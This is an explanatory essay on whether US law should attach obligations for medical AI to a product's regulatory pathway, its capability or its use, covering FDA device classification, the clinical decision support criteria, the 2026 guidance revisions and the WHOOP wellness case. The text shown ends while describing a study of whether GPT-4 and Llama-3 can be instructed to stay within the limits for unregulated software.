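# Should AI obligations attach to the regulatory pathway, the capability or the use?

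## What does it mean for an obligation to attach to a pathway, a capability or a use?

Any law that regulates artificial intelligence needs a trigger, the fact that makes its obligations apply. The trigger can be a product's regulatory pathway, meaning the legal route a product containing AI must follow to market. It can be the AI model's capability, meaning what the model is able to do, regardless of what its seller offers it for. It can also be the system's use, meaning what people actually do with it and for whom. The choice matters because the same model can appear in very different products. Medicine is a good case to study because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drugs and medical devices, has spent decades deciding which products belong in which legal category, and companies have fought some of those decisions in court.

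Suppose a company trains a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and other companies build three products with it. The first is a reference tool for doctors. A doctor enters a patient's diagnosis and test results, and the model returns the treatment options that current guidelines recommend, with links to the relevant passages. The second is a bedside monitor that feeds the model a patient's heart rate and blood oxygen all night and sounds an alarm when the model detects deterioration. The third is a consumer app that lets anyone ask about symptoms or last week's blood sugar. The monitor is hypothetical for now. By September 2026, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images.

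If obligations attach to the pathway, the monitor's maker probably needs the FDA's permission before selling it, while the maker of the reference tool may need none, even though both products use the same model. If they attach to the capability, all three products are treated alike, and the duty falls most naturally on the company that trained the model. If they attach to the use, the obligations depend on what the doctor, the nurse and the app's customer actually do. A customer who adjusts an insulin dose on the app's advice could bring the app under a medical rule even if the seller never mentioned diabetes.

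The model in this example is a *foundation model*. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead, and its definition, which Aspen Digital quotes, adds that developers can integrate the model into a variety of downstream systems. The product that the model is built into is its *host product*.

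### One real rule for each trigger

A pathway rule bases a duty on the product's legal category. For instance, the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* explains that most moderate-risk medical devices need an FDA clearance called a 510(k) before anyone may sell them. The maker of a monitor in that category needs clearance whether the alarm runs on a language model or a fixed threshold.

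SB 53 has a capability trigger, or at least an approximation of one, because it uses computing power as a proxy for ability. The law covers any "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer can calculate the total in advance, and nobody has to test what the model can do before the law applies. The threshold will become outdated, so the state must review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, under the provision quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

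The FDA rule that comes closest to attaching an obligation to use is the last sentence of eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021). Under it, a packer, distributor or seller who intends an article for different uses than the supplier did must provide adequate labeling for the new uses. If a reseller buys the doctors' reference tool and markets it to emergency departments for spotting sepsis, the reseller must provide new labeling, even though the software and the model are the same. Even this rule depends on what a seller intends. A full use rule would bind the *deployer* (the hospital, clinician or business that puts the system to work) according to how the system is actually used with patients.

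### Trigger, content and addressee

A trigger determines only whether a duty applies. What the duty requires and who must perform it are separate choices, though people often conflate the three when they debate AI obligations.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The product falls in a device category that needs clearance | Show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale | The device sponsor, the company that seeks to market the device |
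| SB 53 | Training passed 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The model developer |
| FDA regulation on intended uses | Someone in the supply chain intends a new use | Supply adequate labeling for that use | The packer, distributor or seller |

California's SB 53 shows that what triggers an obligation need not determine what the obligation requires. Its heaviest duty, to write, publish and follow a safety framework, falls only on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and revenue does not measure what a model can do. The framework has to address only "catastrophic risk", which covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Such an incident counts only if the model helps to make certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without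 meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A monitor that misses one patient's sepsis is far outside that definition, however capable its model. Legislators could keep the same trigger and require clinical testing, so the fact that SB 53 does little for patients is not by itself a reason to reject capability as a trigger for medical AI.

People can agree on what triggers an obligation but disagree about who must meet it. In October 2026, groups representing doctors and hospitals were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices built on generative AI. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups want to change who is responsible for the product, but the trigger would still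 be its status as a medical device.

"The makers" may also be two companies, one that trained the model and one that sells the device. Carra, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* that device requirements cover a product's entire development. The developer of a general-purpose model most likely did not follow them, and if it did, its records may not be public. A device sponsor can then have to give the FDA evidence that only the model developer could have kept. In August 2026 the FDA proposed a voluntary scheme in which model developers would submit confidential information for its reviewers to consult. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that device sponsors would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves.

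### The FDA's basic categories

The FDA's *Classification of Products as Drugs and Devices & Additional Product Classification Issues* (2017) sets out two overlapping definitions in US medical product law. A *drug* is, among other things, an article intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or an article other than food intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. A *device* serves the same purposes, but it must be an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, and it must not achieve its primary intended purposes through chemical action in or on the body or by being metabolized. The FDA considers the drug definition so broad that every medical product it regulates meets it in concept, so classification disputes are usually about whether a product also qualifies as a device. A hip implant that provokes a chemical response in the surrounding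 tissue is still a device, because that response is not how the implant restores movement.

A product's legal category can determine whether anyone reviews it before sale. *United States v. An Article of Drug ... Bacto-Unidisk*, a 1969 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a laboratory disc that helps doctors choose an antibiotic. The government could require clearance before sale if the disc was a drug, but if it was a device, the law at the time only prohibited adulterating or misbranding it. Congress has since extended premarket review to devices, so the difference is now smaller for physical products.

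Congress has excluded certain software functions from the term "device", including some *clinical decision support*, meaning software that informs decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's condition. Whether clinical decision support is excluded depends on four statutory criteria. A *function* is one distinct purpose of a product. In *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software makers, the FDA directs companies to repeat the analysis for each function, so a single product can be partly a device. In 2024, for example, the diabetes company Dexcom gave buyers of its over-the-counter glucose sensors a feature that uses generative AI to turn their readings into personal wellness advice. The company said the feature needed no premarket submission, MedTech Dive reported.

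Products that do count as devices fall into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). The FDA assigns the class by the level of control needed to assure safety and effectiveness, and SC CTSI's *Class I Devices*, a guide for medical researchers, names risk to the patient or user as a major factor. The class then largely determines the route to market:

- **510(k) clearance**, for most Class II devices. The sponsor shows "substantial equivalence" to a *predicate*, a device already lawfully on the market.
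- **De Novo classification**, for novel devices of low to moderate risk, which have no suitable predicate.
- **Premarket approval**, for most Class III devices. This is the most demanding of the routes.

Most Class I devices and some in Class II are exempt and need no FDA review before sale.

A product can also fall under *enforcement discretion*, which means that it is legally a device but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements that apply to it. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), applies this policy to software that gives a doctor one recommendation rather than a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the statutory criteria. An example is a program that proposes a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

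A company planning a launch needs no submission for an excluded function, an exempt device or a device under enforcement discretion, but these positions are not equally secure. Enforcement discretion rests on guidance, which does not bind the FDA and which the agency can revise quickly. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one that was 23 days old, although the correction was minor. An excluded function is harder to bring back under regulation. Without a new statute, the health secretary would have to issue a final order, after notice and a comment period, finding that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

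### Why the triggers overlap

The definitions of drug and device both depend on the word "intended". A product's *intended use* is the purpose its seller gives it, which the FDA judges from external evidence. The regulation refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling. Their claims and advertising can show this intent, as can the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it, so a disclaimer on the box is not conclusive.

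Whether a product falls under a medical pathway therefore already depends largely on its intended use. Carra and colleagues worked with 30 staff and patient representatives at Lausanne University Hospital to find uses for language models. They concluded that, under both American and European law, a general-purpose model is not automatically a medical device but may become one when somebody develops or modifies it for a medical purpose.

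A product's capability can bear on its intended use through its design. When the FDA amended the regulation in 2021, it said it may consider a product's characteristics in deciding whether the seller intends it to affect the body (quoted in Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use*, 2021). Read broadly, that might make a model's evident skill at diagnosis count as evidence that its seller intends it for diagnosis. But a general model's design suits thousands of uses, so it is weak evidence that the seller intends any one of them. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, found intended use hard to determine for this reason. They considered an AI scribe that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. To write the note, the model must interpret clinical information, and the note may influence the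 next doctor who reads it. They judged whether such a scribe is a medical device, answering "no" for the US, "probable" for the UK and "possible" for the EU.

How a product is actually used also affects whether it counts as a device, but only to a limited extent. An FDA training presentation describes a product as a device if it is "labeled, promoted or used" in a way that meets the definition. Under the regulation, however, a seller's knowledge that customers use a product for an unlabeled purpose can be evidence of intent, but if the device is already lawfully on the market, knowing that health care providers use it that way is not enough by itself to show intent. Doctors can therefore use an authorized device for purposes well outside its label without changing its legal status.

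A product's regulatory pathway differs from its intended use because it also depends on other facts. One is the product's physical form, as the rule on chemical action shows. Another is whether a regulation already classifies that type of product. If so, the FDA generally follows it, and changing the classification takes a formal rulemaking. The recipient also matters. A software function that gives treatment recommendations can be excluded from the device definition if it gives them to doctors, but the same exclusion doesn't cover functions that give them to patients. The seller's identity may matter too, since the FDA's software guidance expressly leaves out labeling requirements for decision support distributed by drug companies.

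Whether software counts as a device also depends on the type of input. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is "medical information", which excluded software may analyze. A stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a "pattern", and software that analyzes a pattern for a medical purpose remains a device. Congress phrased even this test in terms of what the software is intended to analyze, but in practice the type of input is a fact about engineering. Some of these extra facts, such as whether the user is a patient or a doctor, plausibly track risk, because a patient is less able to check a recommendation. The case for input type is less obvious. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, for a doctor to review and finalize. If the developer adds brain scans to the inputs,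 the software becomes a device that the FDA intends to oversee, even though its purpose is the same and the same doctor reads the result.

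## How does US law decide whether clinical software is a medical device?

Congress set the current boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, their slides for an FDA town hall, list them as administrative support for a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer and display of data, and clinical decision support. Developers of AI tools for doctors mostly look to the exclusion for clinical decision support, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers a software function only if the function meets all four of these criteria:

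1. Input: the function is not intended to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors and similar equipment.
2. Information: it is intended to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as practice guidelines.
3. Recommendation: it is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
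4. Review: it is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

A function with a medical purpose that fails any one of these four criteria remains a device. Software that meets all four is still a device if it meets the statutory test for Class III, the high-risk class. Most of the detail about what the criteria mean comes from the 29 January 2026 version of the FDA's guidance.

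### What goes into the software

The FDA reads the input and information criteria together, with the first describing the kinds of data that make software a device and the second the kinds that do not. This is why it treats a single glucose result differently from a continuous monitor's readings. It also distinguishes a radiologist's report from the image. Software that uses a written report of low bone density to list follow-up options for the doctor need not be a device, but software that analyzes a scan is one, even if it only offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

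The FDA gives little justification for this line beyond noting that it has regulated products with such inputs as devices for many years. A better reason is that when software interprets a scan itself, nobody has already taken responsibility for that step. By contrast, a radiologist has already interpreted the image behind a report, and a laboratory result comes from equipment that the FDA regulates, including the software that turns a chemical reaction into a number.

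The reason is weaker for patterns, where the boundary depends partly on how often measurements are taken. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, and in January 2026 it added that vital signs taken at separate clinical visits generally do not amount to one. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider this a clarification, since the 2022 version already recognized a continuum between single and continuous samples. The FDA's examples show roughly where it draws the line. Software may interpret a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggest intravenous fluids. It is analyzing a pattern if it estimates the size of a heart attack from a 24-hour series of readings of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Hourly oxygen readings are also a pattern, but an average daily step count is not. Genetic sequences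 count as patterns too, although a patient's genome does not change from hour to hour.

This is a problem for a language model that reads a whole medical record. The FDA's example of hourly oxygen readings includes readings that software takes from the electronic record, so storing them as text or numbers does not make them acceptable information. A developer who wants to stay outside the device definition would probably have to restrict which parts of the record the model is meant to analyze.

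The information criterion has become somewhat easier to meet. In 2022 the FDA limited information about a patient to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients, and developers could not easily tell what that covered. It now also accepts information that clinicians do not commonly discuss, if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to patient care. For general medical information, the FDA has in mind peer-reviewed studies, practice guidelines and material independently verified to a similar standard. According to Faruq and Deoras, software that drafts a diagnostic recommendation from sources nobody can verify fails the information criterion, even if it starts from a radiologist's written findings.

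### What comes out, and who receives it

To meet the recommendation criterion, software has to inform a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it. The FDA accepts a list of treatment options, a ranked list, or a list of possible next steps, but not what it calls a "specific" output or directive. Software that detects possible sepsis from a patient's record and sounds an alarm therefore remains a device, even if every input is ordinary medical information.

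Congress also limited the criterion to software that makes recommendations to a "health care professional". The FDA takes this to mean someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care, which includes nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers cannot meet the criterion, however good its explanations are. The FDA's example is a calculator that tells a person with diabetes how much insulin to take.

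The history of the exclusion helps to explain this restriction. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group formed in 2012, had proposed that the FDA not regulate software that was transparent enough for its users to reach their own conclusions. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports the group's reasoning that any remaining error would then fall under the practice of medicine, which state medical boards oversee. That reasoning does not cover a patient who follows bad advice from an app, because medical boards do not oversee patients.

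The FDA does not always enforce device rules against software that counts as a device, and it has separate policies for some low-risk consumer software. Its 2019 draft guidance on decision support also proposed leniency for low-risk decision support aimed at patients. The FDA dropped that position in the final version, and Arnold & Porter (2022) warned that developers who had relied on the draft in good faith might face more scrutiny. The agency did not restore the position in 2026. Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, noted that the 2026 text has no policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers, although the FDA planned to revise its guidance on mobile medical apps during the 2026 fiscal year.

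### Whether the clinician can check the basis

For the review criterion, the FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure. The seller should state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. It should identify the inputs and explain how to obtain them. It should describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. Sellers may take a different approach if clinicians can still review the basis for the software's recommendations themselves.

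One of the FDA's examples is a tool for end-stage kidney disease that lists treatments from practice guidelines. It passes because it identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and flags expected information that was missing from the record. A tool that ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies fails. It discloses its inputs, but it does not provide the full study reports or identify which studies most closely matched the patient. Even if the search method is clear, the doctor lacks the documents needed to check the ranking.

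The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its recommendation. It links this to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. A doctor may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the software did not raise it.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

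The FDA issued two drafts, in 2017 and 2019, before its first final guidance in September 2022. Gonzalez, Won and Javitt (2022), in *The Incredible Shrinking Exemption*, predicted that the final text would extend regulation to many kinds of software that the drafts would have left unregulated. The January 2026 revision reversed part of that change.

| Software function | 2019 draft | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
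|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a doctor | Excluded or under enforcement discretion, depending on the circumstances | Device | Enforcement discretion in some cases |
| One specific recommendation to a doctor | No rule against specific outputs | Device | Enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Low-risk tool for doctors who cannot review its basis | Enforcement discretion proposed | No such policy | No such policy |
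| Low-risk decision support for patients | Enforcement discretion proposed | No such policy | No such policy |

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single answer when it could have given a list. Critics objected that this forced developers to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026, *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*). The FDA's current policy of enforcement discretion meets that objection, though the software is still legally a device, but the agency has not defined when a single option is "clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear why the agency did not change its reading of the statute instead.

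Risk scores changed status in the same revision. In 2022 the FDA said that software failed the recommendation criterion if it told a doctor that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, or calculated the probability of one. Such software might have escaped regulation under the 2019 draft, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). The FDA deleted the statement in 2026 and listed several risk scores as examples of enforcement discretion. One predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Another estimates the risk of death or complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant. The policy fits these scores awkwardly, because a probability is not one of several treatment options. A cardiovascular score that the FDA would have treated as a regulated device on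 5 January 2026 could come under enforcement discretion the next day without any change to its code.

The FDA also moved automation bias and time pressure from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion. Critics had complained that the statutory wording on recommendations does not mention urgency. Urgency fits the review criterion better, since a doctor with no time cannot review the recommendation. The 29 January version only deleted leftover references to urgent decisions.

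Gonzalez and Newberger concluded that the move changes nothing in practice, because urgent tools were devices before and still are. They are right about the tools' legal status, but the move probably affects enforcement. The new policy excuses only software that fails the recommendation criterion and meets all the others. If urgency were still only a reason for failing that criterion, a developer could argue that the policy covered an urgent tool with one appropriate answer. That argument is much harder to make now that urgency also means failing the review criterion. For example, a score that predicts cardiovascular events within the next 24 hours remains under active oversight.

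### The dispute over the statute

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition had lobbied Congress for the exclusion but objected strongly to the FDA's interpretation of it. On 6 February 2023 it petitioned the agency to withdraw the 2022 guidance, arguing that the guidance exceeded the FDA's authority under the Cures Act and intruded on clinical practice. MedTech Dive reported that the coalition wanted the agency to accept that excluded software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that an urgent decision would not automatically make the software a device. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the coalition's lawyer, told Al-Faruque that companies had to choose between following the guidance and the statute, and that the petition gave legal cover to those that chose the statute.

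But some developers welcomed the 2022 text. MedTech Dive named Bayesian Health, which makes software for detecting sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to detect heart conditions from electrical recordings. The guidance clearly classed both kinds of product as devices. Developers that already expect to seek clearance have less to lose from strict rules, and may benefit if the rules are clear.

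The FDA denied the petition on 17 January 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), the agency defended its rule against specific outputs partly by noting that Congress had used the plural "recommendations". It also rejected the complaint about innovation, calling innovation "meaningless" without assurance that the resulting devices are safe and effective.

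The FDA's argument from the plural "recommendations" is weak. Under the federal Dictionary Act, plural words in a statute include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise, and the review criterion refers to a clinician relying on "any" of the recommendations. The FDA has a stronger argument when it distinguishes a recommendation from a directive. But a doctor can reject a single suggestion just as they can reject a list of five, so the number of options is a poor test of whether the software is directing the decision.

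In a second petition, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, argued that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment's protection of free speech, as BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* reported. She objected that the FDA was restricting physicians' professional speech according to its content. The agency denied that petition on the same day, replying that software outputs are not protected speech of this kind and that the guidance would be constitutional even if they were.

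A year later, the FDA relaxed some of the positions it had defended. *Stranger Things* (2026), a National Law Review article from Thompson's law firm, called this perhaps ironic. In practice, the coalition got much of what it wanted for software that gives a single recommendation, but the FDA kept its legal interpretation and still treats software for urgent decisions as a device. The agency also made the changes without inviting public comment, so patients' groups and doctors had no formal chance to object beforehand.

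Some lawyers who had criticized the 2022 text as too strict were uneasy about the new one. Gonzalez and Newberger agreed that the FDA had at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but questioned whether it was now putting innovation ahead of patient safety. They worried about risk scores and likely diagnoses reaching doctors without proper validation. The review criterion offers only limited protection against this. A doctor can see that a score uses smoking and blood pressure, and agree that both are relevant, but cannot know without validation data whether a patient with a score of 12% really has a 12% risk. The FDA recommends that sellers describe their validation studies, but under enforcement discretion it does not review them before sale.

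### Can a language model meet the review criterion?

The FDA does not address language models in the guidance, although its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January revisions as a way to promote AI innovation. The guidance does not rule them out. It lists AI and machine learning among the methods a seller might summarize for the doctor, and its disclosure recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software as well as simple rules. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the 2022 recommendations seemed "virtually impossible to meet", read the new text as requiring less detail. Sellers can now put the facts most relevant to the decision first and make the rest available separately.

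The closest example in the guidance is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The tool works from the radiologist's report, gives the doctor a list of options, and leaves plenty of time for review. The FDA still considers it a device for three reasons. The doctor cannot tell exactly which information from the record the software considered. The seller does not give enough detail about the data, including the mix of sites, ethnicities and breast densities, and whether the validation cases were independent of the development cases. And the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendations.

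A tool built on a language model can deal with the first problem by displaying the text it gave the model. The second is harder, because the company selling the tool can describe its own validation study but may know little about the training data if another company trained the model. The third is harder still, because the reasons a language model gives on request are another output of the same model, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the recommendation.

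Still, the statute requires a doctor to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which is not necessarily the model's internal workings. Suppose the doctors' reference tool, which links its treatment options to guideline passages, also shows which of the patient's details match. The doctor can read each passage and decide whether it applies. The guideline is then the basis, and how the model found it matters much less. The FDA's kidney disease example works the same way, so a language model in a tool like this could plausibly meet the criterion.

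Even here, the doctor can check the passage on the screen but not a newer guideline that the model overlooked, and the FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that do not omit material information. A language model that ranks four treatments faces a further difficulty, because a link beside each treatment would not explain the order. In another of the FDA's examples of software that passes, the software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and the doctor is told how the developers selected the studies and what the ranking is based on. The language model would need to provide an equivalent explanation.

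A model that suggests a diagnosis from patterns it learned in training, without relying on any particular source, probably fails. Danzis and Dworkin find it unclear how the FDA's emphasis on accepted sources fits AI systems that draw on complex patterns, proprietary data or emerging evidence. A doctor could reach an independent diagnosis from the same record, but that would not be a review of the basis for the model's suggestion.

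The FDA treats validation results as one of several disclosures, though its guidance allows alternative approaches. The mammogram tool came with a summary of its performance, and the agency still found the basis for its output impossible to review. A seller might argue that strong clinical results are a sufficient basis, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. That argument has some force, but doctors accept those drugs after the FDA has reviewed the trials, and the seller hopes to avoid FDA review.

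Under the 2019 draft, as Arnold & Porter describe it, the FDA would not have enforced device requirements against certain low-risk software for non-serious conditions, even if the doctor could not independently review its basis. The current guidance has no such allowance. An opaque model fails the review criterion whether it helps doctors manage mild acne or cancer.

### General wellness and the WHOOP letter

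Consumer software can also fall outside the device definition. Section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes software intended to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) adds a broader policy that also covers hardware. The agency does not intend to examine whether a product is a device if it is intended only for general wellness and presents a low risk. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that may be unsafe without specific controls.

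The wellness policy combines a statutory exclusion with enforcement discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), low-risk software that promotes general health without any connection to disease is outside the device definition. Enforcement discretion covers software whose seller claims that healthy habits may help people live well with diabetes, as well as all physical wellness products.

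In 2025 the FDA tested the limits of this policy when it challenged WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, over a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the user calibrates the band once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, and software then estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated it against clinical readings. The company described the feature as a wellness tool and did not seek clearance.

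In its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, the FDA told WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device. The agency argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so anyone who sells such a measurement intends it for diagnosis. It said WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the feature's design, which displayed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge. It also cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, and a company webpage that advertised "medical-grade" insights.

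The FDA added that the feature would fall outside the wellness policy even if its purpose were wellness, because estimating blood pressure is not a low-risk function. A person with hypertension might get a falsely low estimate and feel reassured. If a doctor then measured a high value, both doctor and patient might attribute it to nervousness at the clinic. The condition could go untreated and lead to a stroke or heart failure.

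Critics focused on the argument about intent. In FDA Law Blog's *Blood Pressure Rising*, lawyers objected that device status had long depended on the seller's claims, but the FDA was now relying almost entirely on what the product measured. In effect, the agency had moved the test for device status some way from intended use toward capability. On this reasoning, a seller can do little to keep a product that can estimate blood pressure from being a device.

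The FDA abandoned that position in its wellness guidance of 6 January 2026. Products with non-invasive sensors may now estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose and still count as wellness products, if the seller intends the results only for wellness. The product must not substitute for an authorized device or prompt specific medical action, and it may display values that resemble clinical ones only if they have been validated. One of the guidance's examples is a wrist-worn product for assessing activity and recovery that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, which seems to describe a product like WHOOP's. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that the revision "guts" the warning letter.

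The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. In *Closeout Letter*, Krueger (2026), who had also signed the warning letter, told WHOOP that the agency did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified", citing the company's changes and the new guidance. WHOOP told MedTech Dive that it had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that users would not think the feature was classifying their blood pressure clinically. The company described its changes as "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. By that account, WHOOP changed how it presented the estimates and the FDA changed its policy, but the underlying technology stayed the same.

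The new approach to intent is defensible because a seller's claims affect how people use a reading. The FDA's earlier warning about risk is harder to set aside, because a falsely low reading can reassure someone with hypertension whether or not the seller markets the feature for wellness. In the new guidance, the agency states that the technology in its wrist-worn example poses no safety risk that requires specific controls, but it does not explain what was wrong with its earlier reasoning. Validation should reduce the danger of false readings, but the FDA accepts the manufacturer's own testing as validation and does not review it before sale.

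When a reading is worrying, the wellness conditions also allow the product to suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but not to describe the reading as abnormal or name a medical condition. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers. The restriction would be especially awkward for a chatbot, since a user who receives such a notice will naturally ask why. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA has not settled how the wellness policy applies to products with generative AI. WHOOP's closeout letter covers only the modified blood pressure feature, and Krueger told the company to contact the agency with any questions about future modifications.

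## How differently is the same model treated, and when is that justified?

Suppose a company has one model that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke, and sells it in five versions. The basic version, which gives doctors a patient's long-term risk, is the cardiovascular score from the FDA's decision support guidance. The other four each change something about the basic version.

| Version | Legal status | Duties in practice | What changed |
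|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk, for doctors | Device under enforcement discretion | None that the FDA enforces, if the doctor can review the basis for the score | Nothing (basic version) |
| Risk in the next 24 hours, for doctors | Device under active oversight | FDA review before sale, then quality controls and incident reports | The time horizon |
| Long-term risk, for patients | Device | The same, unless another FDA policy waives them | The user |
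| Wellness wearable | The FDA does not examine whether it is a device | Make no disease claims; validate any values that look clinical | The claim, the inputs and the output |
| Long-term risk, for doctors, with genomic data of unproven relevance | Device under active oversight | FDA review before sale, then quality controls and incident reports | One input |

The guidance covers all three versions for doctors, so they are easy to classify. Active oversight puts a substantial burden on the maker. When the FDA (2026) cleared a sepsis tool in April, it reminded the maker to register the device, label it truthfully, run a quality management system and report adverse events. The maker must also review and document every design change, including changes that need no new clearance.

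The version for patients is a device because its users are not health professionals. For the same reason, it doesn't qualify for the FDA's new leniency toward software that gives a single recommendation.

The wellness version has the least in common with the others. Its seller could not show customers their percentage risk of a heart attack, because that is a statement about disease. The wearable would have to show something else, such as a trend in blood pressure, so it would do a different job even if it used the same model. Oddly, using repeated sensor readings would immediately disqualify a doctor's version from the exclusion, while a wellness product may analyze them for a customer with no medical training.

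The FDA's treatment of software that uses genomic data depends a lot on the form the data comes in. A file of a patient's genetic variants counts as a "pattern", but the FDA accepts software that reads the status of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, from the patient's medical record and suggests that the doctor consider more frequent mammograms.

### The FDA's paired examples

The heart score is one of seven products in the guidance that the FDA says it will leave alone. For each, the agency gives one or two variants that it will regulate, and it describes several of them as having "the same functionality" with one difference. These comparisons are the closest thing in US law to an official answer on when similar software should be treated differently.

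One pair starts from the program that proposes a specific antibiotic. The regulated variant also diagnoses a bacterial infection by analyzing spectroscopy data, which measure how a sample interacts with light. In another pair, software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which a professional must review and finalize. The FDA regulates the software if it also analyzes the image to produce the findings, or if it bases its recommendation on sources that nobody can verify.

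Some of these variants do not quite have "the same functionality." The antibiotic tool has taken on a second task, diagnosing the infection, and a mistake there could lead directly to the wrong drug. The radiology tool that reads the image does part of the radiologist's job. In both cases, the software performs a step that a person or a regulated device would otherwise perform. The functionality is the same in the variant with unverifiable sources and nearly the same in the heart score with genomic data. In those two cases, the FDA objects to the quality of the evidence.

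The FDA also treats similar software differently when the decisions it supports differ in urgency. It leaves alone software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, but regulates software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. It treats risk estimates for planning a lung transplant more leniently than estimates that use near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay.

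A company that makes a conventional risk calculator can keep it on one side of each line, because it produces only the output it was built for. A general language model is harder to confine. A doctor could ask it about a patient's ten-year risk and then mention that the patient now has chest pain, which would move the conversation from the first row of the table to the second.

### Device-like answers from general models

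Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep GPT-4 and Llama-3, in the versions available in May 2024, within the limits for unregulated software. Their preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), gives the details. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorization, used in a doctor's office, and that it could support a professional's judgment but must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an urgent case.

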